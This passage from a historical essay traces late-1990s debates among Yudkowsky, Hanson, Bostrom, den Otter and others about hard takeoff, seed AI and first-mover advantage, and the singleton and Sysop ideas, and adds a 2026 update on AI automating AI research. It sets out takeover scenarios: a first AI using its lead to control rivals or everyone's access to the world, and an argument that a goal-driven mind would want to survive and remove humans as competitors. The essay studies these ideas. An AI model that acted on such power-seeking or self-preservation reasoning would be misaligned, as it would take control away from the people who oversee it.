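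His argument requires only a very large number of computers that can do useful thinking. No machine has to improve itself or be especially intelligent. Hanson answered that even if total computing power was the right thing to measure, it would double about every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind. Hanson was still conceding a good deal, because an economy that doubled every two years would be unlike anything in history. But it would give people years to react, which is closer to a soft takeoff than a hard one.

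Finney wondered whether economic growth would be a good measure. He thought laboratories might produce ideas much faster than society could use them, and that a "social shear" might develop between people who pushed ahead and people who held back. Hanson replied that the ordinary economy had always had more ideas than it could use. By November 1999 Finney had moved towards Hanson's view. He had recently presented mathematics like Moravec's, but now thought it unlikely that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating so many computers and people.

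### Implants, uploads and Neanderthals

Finney's remarks about the group mind in *Marooned in Realtime* prompted Yudkowsky to explain why he preferred AI to enhanced humans. Yudkowsky called intelligence enhancement "a Slow Horizon". It has a two-stage cycle in which intelligent people improve the technology and the technology then has to improve the people. An AI that rewrites its own program has a one-stage cycle. He thought slow enhancement was better for stories, since an author can still write about the characters.

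The neurosurgical methods he had written about needed years of preparation and would work best if surgeons began in infancy. Each new generation would have to grow up before it could design anything better, so the cycle would take about twenty years even if each generation were much cleverer than the last. He conceded that a few enhanced specialists might help write the last lines of the AI's code, but he didn't expect them to become the Singularity themselves.

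This argument from speed gives a clear reason to prefer AI to implants, but it works less well against uploads. An upload is already a program, so in principle it could alter itself without waiting for surgery or for a child to grow up. Yudkowsky considered a similar case in *Singularity Analysis* when he asked what would happen if he could suddenly reprogram his own neurons. He didn't know whether he could become superhuman that way, and thought he would probably cripple himself by accident first. Nobody had designed the brain to be edited, whereas an AI's designers could at least try to make its code understandable to it.

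Yudkowsky repeatedly used early humans to show how suddenly intelligence could change things. He called the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, "a very sharp event". On 17 September he asked whether anyone could have predicted them by extrapolating from Neanderthals. He imagined Neanderthals observing that however intelligent a superneanderthal might be, there are only so many bananas to pick. The example is a good reason not to assume that a smarter mind will only do more of what we already do, but it doesn't show how long the change will take.

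Hanson challenged Yudkowsky on the Cro-Magnon comparison. The Cro-Magnons may have appeared quickly compared with a million years, he argued, but their numbers didn't increase a hundredfold in a few years. They grew faster, but did not leap to a much higher level. Hanson thought history did suggest that future growth might be faster, but this was "far from support" for gods appearing within weeks. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had made people more intelligent, and their intelligence had then changed culture and population, but it had never improved the evolution that produced it. If Yudkowsky was right, though, the Cro-Magnons weren't an example of a hard takeoff either. In the same message in which he mocked the Neanderthals, he insisted that reasoning by analogy was worthless, including the analogies on his own side.

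### The argument after 1998

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the dispute in 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts. The posts, which they later collected, include Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff" and "Recursive Self-Improvement" and Hanson's "I Heart Cyc," in which he still defended Lenat. Yudkowsky's "Sustained Strong Recursion" considered what would happen if Intel's engineers had much older or much newer computers on their desks. He guessed that Moore's Law would hardly change, with a doubling every seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen. This is far from the recursive Moore's Law of 1996, although giving engineers faster computers is not the same as making them think faster. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a later technical paper by Yudkowsky, identified the central issue as the returns a mind gets from reinvesting its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. Hanson had raised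 the same issue on the list in November 1996.

By 2026 researchers could measure some of the feedback that Yudkowsky had to imagine. According to *When AI builds itself*, which the AI company Anthropic published in June, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In a fixed test of making a small AI model train faster, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People are still better at choosing which problems to work on. Like Hanson, Anthropic believes that most progress in AI is incremental, but it adds that Claude is now good at this kind of work, which was Clark's point. In September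 Cunningham and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), distinguished ordinary feedback from a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems alone are enough to speed up progress, without any growth in human labour or training compute. In a summary published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, two of them describe the paper's numerical estimates as very loose. The most uncertain quantity is how much more capable models would speed up the search for better algorithms. They discuss several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but can't rule out a long and rapid one. AI now helps to improve AI, as Yudkowsky expected, but nobody has established that the feedback can sustain itself, with k at 1 or more.

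### Speed without a single AI

Someone could accept all of this and still expect many superhuman minds. In the growth model, the variable I can stand for the ability of one program or of a whole civilisation without changing the mathematics. Moravec's equations describe the world's knowledge and all its computers. Finney added up the computing power of everyone's machines. Vinge's favourite outcome was a very hard but finely distributed takeoff.

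Yudkowsky wrote that an AI is "a single person", but he was assuming this to explain why its progress would be uneven, and he added in brackets that it wasn't necessarily true. He gave no reason why several projects could not have self-improving AIs at the same time, or why one such AI could not make copies of itself that later developed different goals.

The dates also make it hard to explain his turn by the hard-takeoff argument alone. In November 1996 he already believed that progress would run away within a few years of human-level AI, but he still expected many machines to do the work. By 1998 he had changed his mind about where the feedback came from. Feedback from faster research involves the whole computer industry, while feedback from redesign can happen inside one program that somebody has to write. This change made a single AI seem possible and gave him something to build.

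Max More doubted that an AI would go straight past human level, and Robin Hanson doubted that its abilities would grow faster than the difficulty of its problems. These doubts help explain why neither was persuaded to concentrate all effort on the first seed AI. Yudkowsky no longer argued the point in the *Plan to Singularity*, which assumed from the start that a seed AI would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. Whether any other mind could still oppose its decision would depend on how far ahead the first AI got and how it used its lead.

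## First-mover reasoning and the race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky had two reasons for wanting a superhuman mind soon. He feared a war fought with nanotechnological weapons, perhaps within ten years, and thought that only a superhuman mind could prevent it. He also expected the first such mind to get so far ahead that it could decide what happened next, whatever anybody else wanted. He put the two reasons in neighbouring sentences of the *Plan to Singularity*: people had to create an AI to win, and to outrace nanotechnology to avoid losing. Neither belief implies the other, since a person could dread nanotechnology and still expect thousands of AIs to share the world afterwards, or expect the first AI to take charge even if nobody had ever built a nanoweapon.

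### Ten years to make up, or thirty

Yudkowsky dated technologies in "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) time. A CRNS date is the year a technology would arrive if work on it continued at its present pace and no other technology on his list came first and helped. He said the dates were only his best guesses. For nanotechnology, he started with Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995. Yudkowsky put the even-odds date at 2012, with a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020. After reports of breakthroughs and large new investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier.

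His other dates are below. The last two columns are arithmetic, with 2000 as the start and 2010 as the deadline.

| Technology | Date at the current rate | Years after nanotechnology | Speed-up needed to arrive by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 | 5 | 1.5 times |
| AI | 2020 | 10 | 2 times |
| Headbands that join mind and computer | 2020 | 10 | 2 times |
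| People altered in childhood start to contribute | 2030 | 20 | 3 times |
| Uploading | 2040 | 30 | 4 times |
| Uploading everywhere | 2060 | 50 | 6 times |

AI research would have to move twice as fast as it was, or four times as fast to meet the 2005 date that Yudkowsky preferred. He thought this was plausible because AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to accelerate, but he considered it basically impossible for uploading to come first. An extropian who feared nanotechnology could still hope for uploads, which might well make a better future, but they would come thirty years too late. Drexler's own date didn't help much, since it still left uploading twenty-five years behind nanotechnology and AI only five.

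Each date assumes no help from the other technologies, so nobody would have had to wait until 2040. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) thought that strong nanotechnology would quickly lead to superhuman AI, since engineers could use it to build much faster copies of the best human brains. The danger therefore lay in the time between the first weapons and the first superhuman mind, which might be short.

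Yudkowsky expected nanotechnological weapons to come before devices that could operate inside a living body, because such devices are far more advanced than weapons that work in the open air. He thought the gap would be long enough for a war, but he still made plans for that period. He suggested that somebody might attach nanodevices to a person's neurons and try every imaginable way of increasing the brain's raw power, to produce someone who could write a seed AI or at least save humanity from the mess. He also advised making sure that nanotechnology companies such as Zyvex knew who the Singularitarians were beforehand.

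The dates in Yudkowsky's table are a much weaker argument against enhancement than against uploading. Re-engineered adults come five years before AI, and headbands arrive in the same year as it. Yudkowsky called the re-engineered adults Zetetics and thought they might be reliably hard to corrupt, which would make them good people to put in charge of nanotechnology. His objection to them was their lack of power, which was unrelated to the deadline. He thought that no government or company of the day would hand them ultimate power, so despite their excellent judgement they would have no means of stopping anybody.

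### The war he expected

Yudkowsky imagined powerful organisations developing military nanotechnology as fast as they could, keeping it from everybody else, and using it at once for blackmail or attack. He expected individuals inside and outside those organisations to try to seize it. He thought most people on Earth would probably be casualties, and that all life in the solar system might end. The Cold War did not reassure him, because he believed that nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons had no such limitations.

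He admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture. He had looked for an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through and what people could do with it at each stage, but hadn't found one. This is a serious gap in an argument about dates, because he didn't know how soon the first crude devices would become useful weapons, and whether a superhuman mind could arrive in time depends on that.

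He also thought the mere prospect of nanotechnology might set off a nuclear war. Such a war probably wouldn't kill everyone, but it would set civilisation back ten to fifty years, and the survivors would then face the same race again. He proposed recording what people knew about AI and computing hardware somewhere likely to survive, perhaps in Australia, to give AI a better chance the next time.

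Bostrom shared the fear in a milder form. He doubted that any major nation would deliberately kill the human race, and worried more about terrorists, mad individuals, and Cold War-style stand-offs. Billy Brown disagreed with Yudkowsky and thought people had a very good chance of surviving such technologies even without an early seed AI. He still wanted faster progress because more people would die the longer it took to reach practical immortality, which was a reason to want AI as soon as possible even without a deadline.

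The deadline predates the *Plan*. In a March 1999 message that den Otter quoted back at him, Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of survival. He thought a seed AI would most realistically reach superhuman intelligence in 2020, but he expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. At best the AI might be ready in 2006, but a war could come as early as 2003. He called this the basic, practical case for a Singularity and said his more altruistic argument supplemented it.

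By then he had been planning a seed AI for at least six months, so the message can't show that fear of nanotechnology made him start. But he wrote in the *Plan* that he had lived with the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven, so the fear may be much older than his dated statements of it. He may also have raised it to persuade others. In December 1998 he had said that he didn't care what happened to the human race after the Singularity, while den Otter very much wanted to stay alive.

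### How large a lead a head start gives

Building an AI on time would not have been enough to prevent this war. If researchers had built a somewhat superhuman AI in 2009 and it had improved slowly, it might well have led to the weapons sooner, since Bostrom thought that superhuman AI and nanotechnology would each quickly lead to the other. To keep the peace, somebody would have to be able to stop every government, company and individual who wanted to use the weapons.

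Yudkowsky's goal in the *Plan* was at least one transhuman "with enough power to prevent catastrophe". One of his planning rules was to assume that in any large group, at least one person will do the thing you are worried about. Under that rule, deterring most people isn't enough, so the transhuman has to be able to control everyone. There could be several transhumans, but they would have to agree, or one would have to be able to overrule the others. The deadline is therefore a reason to build a seed AI only if the AI would also have a decisive advantage.

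Whether it would have one depends on the speed of the takeoff. Imagine two projects that follow the same path, with one starting later than the other. If the head start is L and ability doubles every D, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

| Time for ability to double | Advantage from a six-month head start | Head start needed for a thousandfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.2 times | 20 years |
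| One year | 1.4 times | 10 years |
| One month | 64 times | 10 months |
| One week | About 67 million times | 10 weeks |

If a project is only 1.2 times as able as its nearest rival, two or three rivals together could easily outdo it. It's hard to say what 67 million times the ability would mean, but no alliance of rivals would make up the difference. In the timetable Yudkowsky had posted in October 1999, the AI needed only five hours to get from its breakthrough to a planet-wide Singularity, so a head start of one day would have been plenty.

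Yudkowsky both expected and wanted the change to be fast. He wrote in the *Singularitarian Principles* that if the Singularity happened in public and took longer than milliseconds, it would be "a madhouse", with everyone who took it seriously trying to affect it. In the *Plan* he used the same word for a world full of competing nanotechnological powers. In both cases he feared many people acting at once, which his extropian friends tended to see as a source of good things.

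Growing quickly isn't enough to keep the leader ahead forever. If both projects run into the same physical limits, the follower gets there six months later and is then as capable as the leader. To stay ahead, the first AI has to use its lead while it lasts, either to take control of what the follower needs or to stop it from continuing. An AI that didn't want to interfere with anybody would lose its advantage.

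The table also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the follower can copy each improvement one week after the leader makes it, the leader is only ever a week ahead, no matter how early it started, and with weekly doubling it is only twice as able. Anders Sandberg thought something like this was the normal case. In March 1999 he complained that people on the list discussed Powers without checking their ideas against reality. He wrote that technology doesn't necessarily jump, and that if somebody has a piece of knowledge, many others very likely have it or are close to it.

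A seed AI might be an exception, because its improvements are changes to its own code. It wouldn't have to publish them, and human rivals might not understand them if it did. But the *Plan* was an odd way to seek this advantage, since the AI's central architecture would be open source. Yudkowsky also hoped that companies would use their computers to find improvements that everyone could share. A rival with enough money could have taken the published code, rented its own supercomputer and begun the last stage at about the same time. The private team of 2001 had a much better chance of keeping a lead. Yudkowsky gave a different reason for switching to a private team, though, and secrecy may not have been a factor.

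In 1998 Yudkowsky didn't think his own circle was ahead of anyone. That September somebody on the list claimed that transhumanists had a huge edge, and Yudkowsky evidently wrote a reply denying it. He wrote that they had no money or power, and that if all the extropians worked together it would simply slow things down. He allowed that Zyvex and the MIT laboratories might have an edge, and that perhaps he did too, if one was generous about his AI design.

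### Who should be the first Power

Den Otter agreed with Yudkowsky that the first Power would have everyone else at its mercy, but he drew almost the opposite conclusion. On 25 March 1999 he wrote that a Singularity was acceptable only if you personally transcended. He considered any other Power an unacceptable threat, whether it had begun as a person or a program, because no human could predict what it would do. He thought a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until they could transcend. He was less afraid of nanotechnology, which he called fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people. If a war came, he would wait it out in space, perhaps on Mars, while research on uploading continued.

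Brown doubted that a refuge on Mars would help, since an industrial civilisation needs hundreds of thousands of specialists, and several million people to keep improving its technology. Lyle Burkhead told the participants that their discussion looked bizarre to an outsider. He also said, in a passage that another list member quoted, that they were as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists, and maybe more so.

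Yudkowsky answered den Otter the same day with an argument meant to persuade a completely selfish person. He reasoned that if Powers that began as AIs are hostile to humans, Powers that began as humans almost certainly will be too, so only the first human to transcend would gain anything. Among six billion people, he argued, even someone who devoted himself to the project would have at most one chance in a hundred of being first, and all the contenders would also be sabotaging one another. Waiting would make a war more likely, and AI would be possible long before uploading. He concluded that a selfish person should help build an AI as fast as possible and hope that it would be friendly and upgrade him gently.

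This argument is strong given his own numbers. In a remark that Brown quoted, he described how the Powers would treat people as a fifty-fifty coin flip. If your own efforts give you at most a 1% chance of success, you should prefer the AI unless you are more than 99% sure that it will be hostile. Den Otter was pessimistic, but it isn't clear that he was that pessimistic. In January 2000 he put the chance that superintelligences would kill everyone at "much greater than 50%", and in the same message he conceded that it was hardly realistic for him to be the first Power.

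Yudkowsky used similar reasoning in the *Plan* against people who might sabotage AI because they preferred uploading. The value of an action, he wrote, depends on the probability it gives to each future and on how good that future is:

value of an action = sum of (probability of each future × value of that future)

In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity, while another has a 20% chance of war and a 45% chance of a Singularity. If a Singularity counts as +1, war as −1 and everything else as 0, the first action is worth 0.20 and the second 0.25. The second is better although it makes a Singularity less likely, and it stays better as long as war is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good. Sabotage would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and war more likely, so he thought it was a mistake even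 for someone who had good reason to prefer uploads. He admitted that he had never done this arithmetic for a real decision, and said that a rough sense of the quantities was usually enough.

The weak point is the one chance in a hundred, which Den Otter proposed to improve by having a small group pool its money and talent and upload all its members at the same moment. Nobody would then be first, though he had no idea what would happen afterwards. Michael Lorrey objected that the earliest uploads would be expensive and would become cheaper only as more people used the technology, so somebody would have to go first. He suggested testing the candidates with lie detectors and having them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter thought this would catch only the bad liars, and that even the most altruistic person might turn into a genocidal Power after uploading.

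When they returned to the problem that summer, Yudkowsky said that the first uploads would be more like suicide volunteers, so if they were charitable people, it would be much safer to go in the second wave. Den Otter proposed starting with animals and then using humans who did not understand what uploading could make of them. He was sure that eager, fairly clueless volunteers would be easy to find. But by his own account, a volunteer who survived and later understood what he had become would have had everyone at his mercy.

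Brown saw no reason to worry about the first upload. He described the brain as a huge mass of interconnected neural nets, which one uploaded person would have little hope of improving much alone. By the time that person finished a first crude change, many other people would have been uploaded too, which is roughly how Hanson's economy of uploads begins. Brown thought a seed AI was different because it would have a module for understanding code and a design that a person could understand with reasonable effort. He expected an AI closely modelled on the brain to improve as slowly as an upload.

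Brown thought that whether anyone gained a decisive advantage depended entirely on how hard it was for a mind to raise its own intelligence. If it was easy, he wrote, a seed AI would become a Power before anyone noticed. If it was hard, there would never be a single Power, and different kinds of transhuman minds would improve themselves as a society. Neither outcome frightened him, because he couldn't imagine a Power caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms.

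### Whether the starting point matters

Yudkowsky preferred an AI partly because he didn't trust people. He wrote that if he had to protect somebody's interests, he wouldn't trust any mind unless he could see its source code, and that he would trust Elisson, the AI he was designing, over himself. He thought den Otter trusted his own mind only because den Otter didn't know how it worked. But Elisson existed only as a design, so Yudkowsky was comparing people whose faults he knew with a program that had no source code to inspect.

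Yudkowsky also named Lee Daniel Crocker, another list member, as the kind of altruistic person a large organisation would choose for its first upload. Crocker replied that, in the organisation's place, he wouldn't trust himself. Yudkowsky answered that neither of them would do anything irrevocable before becoming intelligent enough to reach the same truth from any starting point. He was more worried that a newly enhanced mind might run amok before it got that far. He allowed that fully developed Powers might still be sensitive to how they began, and said that everyone else had to weigh the two possibilities against each other.

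If all Powers end up with the same goals, the people who build the first one gain very little by being first, because they can't choose what it will want. The AI has the decisive advantage, and its makers have only caused it to exist sooner. This helps explain why Yudkowsky was so keen to hurry but relaxed about who won.

Bostrom thought the builders' choices might matter a great deal. In November 1998 he wrote that Yudkowsky expected whatever came after the Singularity to take care of itself, but that for all anyone knew, several futures were possible and human decisions before the final moments might determine which one came about. The next month Bostrom (1998) argued for building a moral system into a superintelligence, which would be able to work out what people meant by words like "good" and how they intended to apply them. Yudkowsky had called this "exactly the wrong answer". On Bostrom's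 view, though, whoever builds the first Power can decide what happens next, which makes it more important to be first and makes the prospect of somebody else being first more frightening.

### The singleton

Bostrom already had a word, "singleton", for a power that faces no external competition. The earliest dated use of the word in this sense among the surviving list posts is from 8 September 1998, the third day of Hanson's open debate. Yudkowsky had mentioned Bostrom's idea of a "noncompetitive ecology", and Bostrom wrote back to correct him. Only physical nature and its own standards would constrain a singleton, he wrote, but it could still allow fierce competition inside itself. He also stated a "singleton thesis", that a permanent singleton would form before very long.

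Bostrom must have coined the word "singleton" earlier, because he introduced the definition with "I defined" and gave the address of a long, unfinished paper about it. In a footnote to *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) called the piece a write-up of informal remarks he had published in 2002, so a reader who relied on the footnote would date the idea about four years too late.

In November 1998 Bostrom was still looking for a good definition of a singleton, but he was clear that it need not be one mind. It could contain many independent minds, including human ones. He associated the idea with global efficiency. Hanson had described a race to colonise space in which competitors waste shared resources, and Bostrom thought a singleton would prevent this. It could pursue almost any goal, including letting humans and posthumans do as they liked without coercion.

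By 2005 Bostrom had settled on defining a singleton as a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. The agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart, or an upload that had become superintelligent and taken over the world. It could even consist of many separate cultures that had come to share the same values. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. This could happen if somebody gained a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology and used it to stop everyone else from catching up.

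A singleton can have widely distributed hardware, work and minds, as long as power at the top isn't distributed. It also doesn't have to come from a seed AI, and a person who expected a singleton in 1998 might have been thinking of a federation. Bostrom listed the dangers as well as the benefits, writing that "all the eggs are in one basket." People can leave a badly run state, and its neighbours can overtake it, but neither would help against a bad singleton.

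### The Sysop

In March 2000, Yudkowsky reopened the old argument in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (Yudkowsky, 2000) and offered den Otter a world he might be willing to live in. He still thought that if something forces all advanced minds towards the same final goals, people could do nothing about it. But he now believed that if nothing does, programmers could give an AI "momentum", a set of instructions it would carry out for lack of anything better to do. He called the result a Sysop Mind, after the system operator who runs a shared computer.

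The Sysop would let den Otter upload himself and increase his intelligence, but it would have instructions not to let him harm others. It would therefore have to stay more intelligent than him, however much he improved himself. It might keep much stronger defences than his, but Yudkowsky thought it would more likely control his access to the outside world. Den Otter would act by sending requests through the Sysop, much as a program opens a file through the operating system. The Sysop would grant any request that didn't conflict with its goals, so quickly and easily that he might as well have been the Sysop himself. Yudkowsky conceded that this might sound constricting, but doubted that it would feel that way.

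Den Otter had often objected that a mind with any goals must want to survive. He argued that it would see humans as threats and get rid of them, because they could become minds of the same kind and compete with it for resources. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could want to survive, and even to stay superior, without taking all the resources. If one of its goals was to let every human become all they could be, destroying humans would defeat that goal. This argument works if the programmers can install such a goal and it lasts, but Yudkowsky admitted a significant probability that something would override the goal.

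He had a weaker answer to den Otter's objection from the year before. Den Otter had written that he would rather have no Singularity than live at the mercy of posthuman gods, and that libertarians and other freedom-loving people would have to agree. Under the Sysop, den Otter could do nearly anything he liked, but he could never catch up with the mind that permitted it. His objection was about who would have the power, not whether the arrangement would feel constricting. This was hardly the shared power that More's principles had favoured. A Sysop could let billions of minds live as they chose, trade with one another and form any societies they wanted, but only as long as that one ruler went on allowing it.

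Finally, Yudkowsky wrote that it was realistic to create a seed AI with Sysop instructions before 2015, but not to upload a thousand people at the same moment by then. He also argued that anyone who could arrange for humans to do the job could build an AI to do it instead. In this message, he used the deadline to rule out den Otter's group, and the Sysop's decisive advantage to explain how it could keep its promises.

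*Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, had a section on the Sysop, but by then it was only one of the futures the design had to handle. Yudkowsky wrote that some futurists pictured an AI running a city's traffic, while others pictured one as the "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. A perfectly Friendly AI should behave well in either role. He thought it prudent to assume that nobody could forcibly constrain an AI and that it might very quickly go far beyond human level. If those assumptions were right and the AI's first goals could last, it mattered very much who wrote them.

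## An engineering project that needed one thing to build

Yudkowsky and his recruits perhaps settled on a single AI because they had moved from predicting the future to trying to cause a Singularity. For that they needed something they could specify, programmers who could build it and donors who would pay for it. Nobody can draw up a blueprint for a market of many minds or say when it is finished. Such a market was enough for a forecaster like Hanson, who could work out what uploads would earn without hiring anyone.

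### Navigation and futurism

In an appendix to the *Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky contrasted his own approach with that of futurists. Futurists make predictions, he wrote, and the ones on television usually present a single future as either a utopia or a dystopia. He called his own skill "navigation", the art of choosing between futures, and signed the document "Navigator". A navigator cares less about how likely a future is than about how much an action would change its likelihood.

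Two people can therefore agree on every forecast and still work on different things. Suppose uploads have a 40% chance of coming first, seed AI has a 5% chance, and the remaining 55% is disaster. Suppose a small group can't hurry uploading but could raise the chance of seed AI to 15% and cut the chance of disaster to 45%. Uploads would still be the better bet, but a group that would be happy with either outcome should work on the AI. Yudkowsky could have moved from many minds to one in this way without changing his forecast.

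Yudkowsky's rules of navigation also excluded much of what other extropians wanted to do about the future. He credited one rule to Dan Clemmensen, who thought existing society was good enough to reach the Singularity. Clemmensen believed modest reforms would hardly change the date and radical ones would probably delay it by causing upheaval. Yudkowsky shortened this to "Don't meddle", and warned against getting sidetracked into sociology or politics. By that standard, Hanson's betting markets and any campaign for the decentralised society in More's principles were distractions. A reader who accepted the rule would stop working on the institutions a distributed future needs, without having heard any argument that such a future was unlikely or bad.

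Yudkowsky didn't strictly keep to the rule that a project can't aim at a market. In June 1999 he told O'Regan that he had to "shove the entire computing community in a certain direction". Much of the *Plan* is about starting an AI industry, in which companies would apply the same basic software to hundreds or thousands of different tasks. He planned to create this market by building the first tools and giving them away, though he didn't want to stop there.

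### Flare, Aicore and Elisson

Yudkowsky wanted people to start by building Flare, a programming language. In Flare the program, its data and the record of what it was doing at any moment would all be in XML, a general format for labelled information. Programmers could then attach notes to any part of a program, and other programs could read them. A note might record that one step is there only to catch a rare error. Yudkowsky called this an "annotative" language and considered it closer to human thought, because people also note arbitrary facts about things and reason from them. An AI that rewrites programs needs to know the purpose of each piece of code, which programmers usually keep in their heads or, at best, in separate documentation.

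Flare would come in stages. Flare Zero would have 50% to 80% of the functions he wanted, Flare One would be the complete language, and Flare Two would have AI built into it.

Aicore, the shared AI architecture, would develop alongside the language. Yudkowsky compared its first version, Chrystalyn, to a picture of a mind and later versions to a sculpture of one. The last version would be a mind. In Chrystalyn, people would write the knowledge and connect the modules by hand. By the third version, the AI would learn the connections and begin to improve parts of its own code.

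A "self-optimizing compiler", an idea he credited to Clemmensen, would combine Flare and Aicore. It would translate any program into Flare, where an AI could understand it, and then into fast machine code. An AI with this compiler could read all of its own program, including parts first written in another language.

The final seed AI on Yudkowsky's timeline was Elisson. Its programmers would start from the best available Aicore, explain to the AI every level of its design and the reasons behind it, and give the AI the goal of thinking better. Yudkowsky wrote that everything earlier on the timeline existed "only to create the largest possible support base" for Elisson, or for other AI projects if Elisson failed.

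By January 2000 he had one thing to build, and he had planned a language, an industry and a good part of the world's computing around it. A seed AI also suits a project because the work has an end. Its makers would have nothing left to plan once Elisson was intelligent enough to lead the effort, whereas people who want to enhance human beings or improve markets can always do more.

He thought the last step might be fairly cheap. If the Institute's own computers weren't powerful enough, renting better ones for a few days might cost a couple of million dollars. He thought the Institute should also have a small nanotechnology laboratory ready, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He expected a superintelligence to use that equipment to develop full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most. He added that he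 was no expert on nanotechnology and could be completely wrong.

But Elisson was the part of the project he could specify least. Even Flare, the most conventional part, was half a megabyte of notes with no final design, and he apologised for "aggravated vaporware". He thought he could write Flare up in about a month and hand it to any competent and creative programmer, but the AI would need his help throughout, and probably further discoveries. If he had only wanted a target that a team could specify, Flare would have been a much better choice. He hoped for a usable Flare Zero in one to two years and a substantial number of Aicore users in about four, which left six years for everything else before his target date of 2010. He refused to schedule anything beyond the first versions of either, calling that "pointless and unrealistic".

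### Two developers and $300,000

Yudkowsky's best guess was that the project would need about $100,000 to start, and that $300,000 should be available to make sure it survived for at least three years. This would pay for one developer to work on Flare and for Yudkowsky to work on Aicore. If there was no money, he knew of three people who might volunteer part-time. With about $30,000, one could launch the project and hope that grants followed.

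He gave rough figures for how the Institute might grow, and warned that even their order of magnitude was a guess.

| Stage | Money | What the Institute could do |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 | Obtain nonprofit status and look for donors |
| Short term | $100,000 to $1 million | Run one or two projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| Middle term | About $10 million | Employ development teams and writers, and perhaps begin a minimal Elisson project |
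| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | Pay for Elisson and supporting research, and perhaps own a supercomputer |

For comparison, he noted that the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, had spent $404,000 in 1997.

He wanted to fund Flare first, although Aicore was on the critical path (the steps nobody could skip) and Flare wasn't. Flare was easier to explain, and more people could use it. Above all, it would give the Institute something to show for its work, and he thought an organisation needs some successes along the way to grow. He admitted that he instinctively felt guilty about spending time on anything except AI.

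Yudkowsky expected most of the early money to come from rich individuals and private foundations, and foundations usually pay for particular projects. If none would support Aicore, he was prepared to develop an AI that taught children mathematics. He liked that project for its own sake but called it a last resort, because it would mean "a genuine change of focus". He rejected venture capital because an investor would probably insist on owning the architecture, and the project would end up with ten full-time developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers.

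Donors and programmers were more likely to pull the project away from seed AI than towards it, because a programming language was easier to staff and educational software was easier to fund. Yudkowsky had already chosen seed AI as his goal and used both to support it.

### A path found in reverse

The dates support the same conclusion. Yudkowsky published the seed AI design in September 1998, when he had no institute, budget or staff whose needs could have dictated his choice. Working backwards from the seed AI, he saw what he took to be the whole path only on 28 April 1999, more than seven months later. He also said that he had described the seed AI long before he thought of Flare.

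Yudkowsky's plans could have made the choice of seed AI harder to reverse. When he announced the Singularitarian list on 4 April 1999, he offered members a place to pool their resources, propose businesses and ask for investment, and he didn't require them to agree on a technology. Three weeks later he had a sequence of steps with roles for programmers, donors and publicists, all leading to Elisson. By 17 September he had told the list about a draft called *Creating the Singularity*, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which covers the organisation he later helped to found. Anyone who now preferred implants would have had to propose a different sequence, with its own first product and reasons for donors to pay.

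### Opposition and a cheaper mind

In June 1999 Yudkowsky still wanted to run the AI over the internet, using something like distributed.net, which pooled the spare capacity of volunteers' computers. He dropped this plan mainly because he feared that gathering a huge number of machines in public view would attract regulation or protest. If the project rented a supercomputer instead, far fewer people would have to know what it was doing, so legislators would be less likely to cripple it.

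He also wanted what he called a solid operation, one that didn't depend on unusual luck or effort. He had thrown away long, carefully polished parts of an earlier draft after realising how many things could go wrong with an AI running across the internet. He recommended keeping copies of the project's materials in several countries and being ready to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China.

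A forecaster has no reason to worry about any of this, so the needs of a project do explain the change. But Yudkowsky changed only the hardware. He still planned to run one AI, now on a rented machine instead of everybody's computers.

He gave a different kind of reason for dropping the open-source industry, writing that he had come to understand seed AI better and might be able to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. According to Timelines Wiki, he announced on 1 September 2000 that large parts of the *Plan* were obsolete. This was only five weeks after the Institute's founding and about three and a half months after he published the new design. The new theory therefore came before the new strategy, as his explanation requires.

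The discovery was also convenient. He had argued in the *Plan* that no single project with a realistic budget could build a mind, and he now belonged to a single project with a small budget. An organisation of that size could hardly create a worldwide industry, but it could employ a few researchers. He may have sincerely believed that the problem had become easier, which is the only reason given in the documents, and also found this belief easier to accept because he had an institute to run.

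### The Singularity Institute

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. The Atkinses, whom the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) describes as internet entrepreneurs, also provided money. In the earlier *Plan*, Yudkowsky had hoped to find wealthy supporters from Silicon Valley. He had also asked for someone else to be the founder, because he thought he had the wrong personality to run an organisation and wanted to work on the AI. Within seven months he had found roughly the kind of supporters he wanted, but no one to take his place as a founder.

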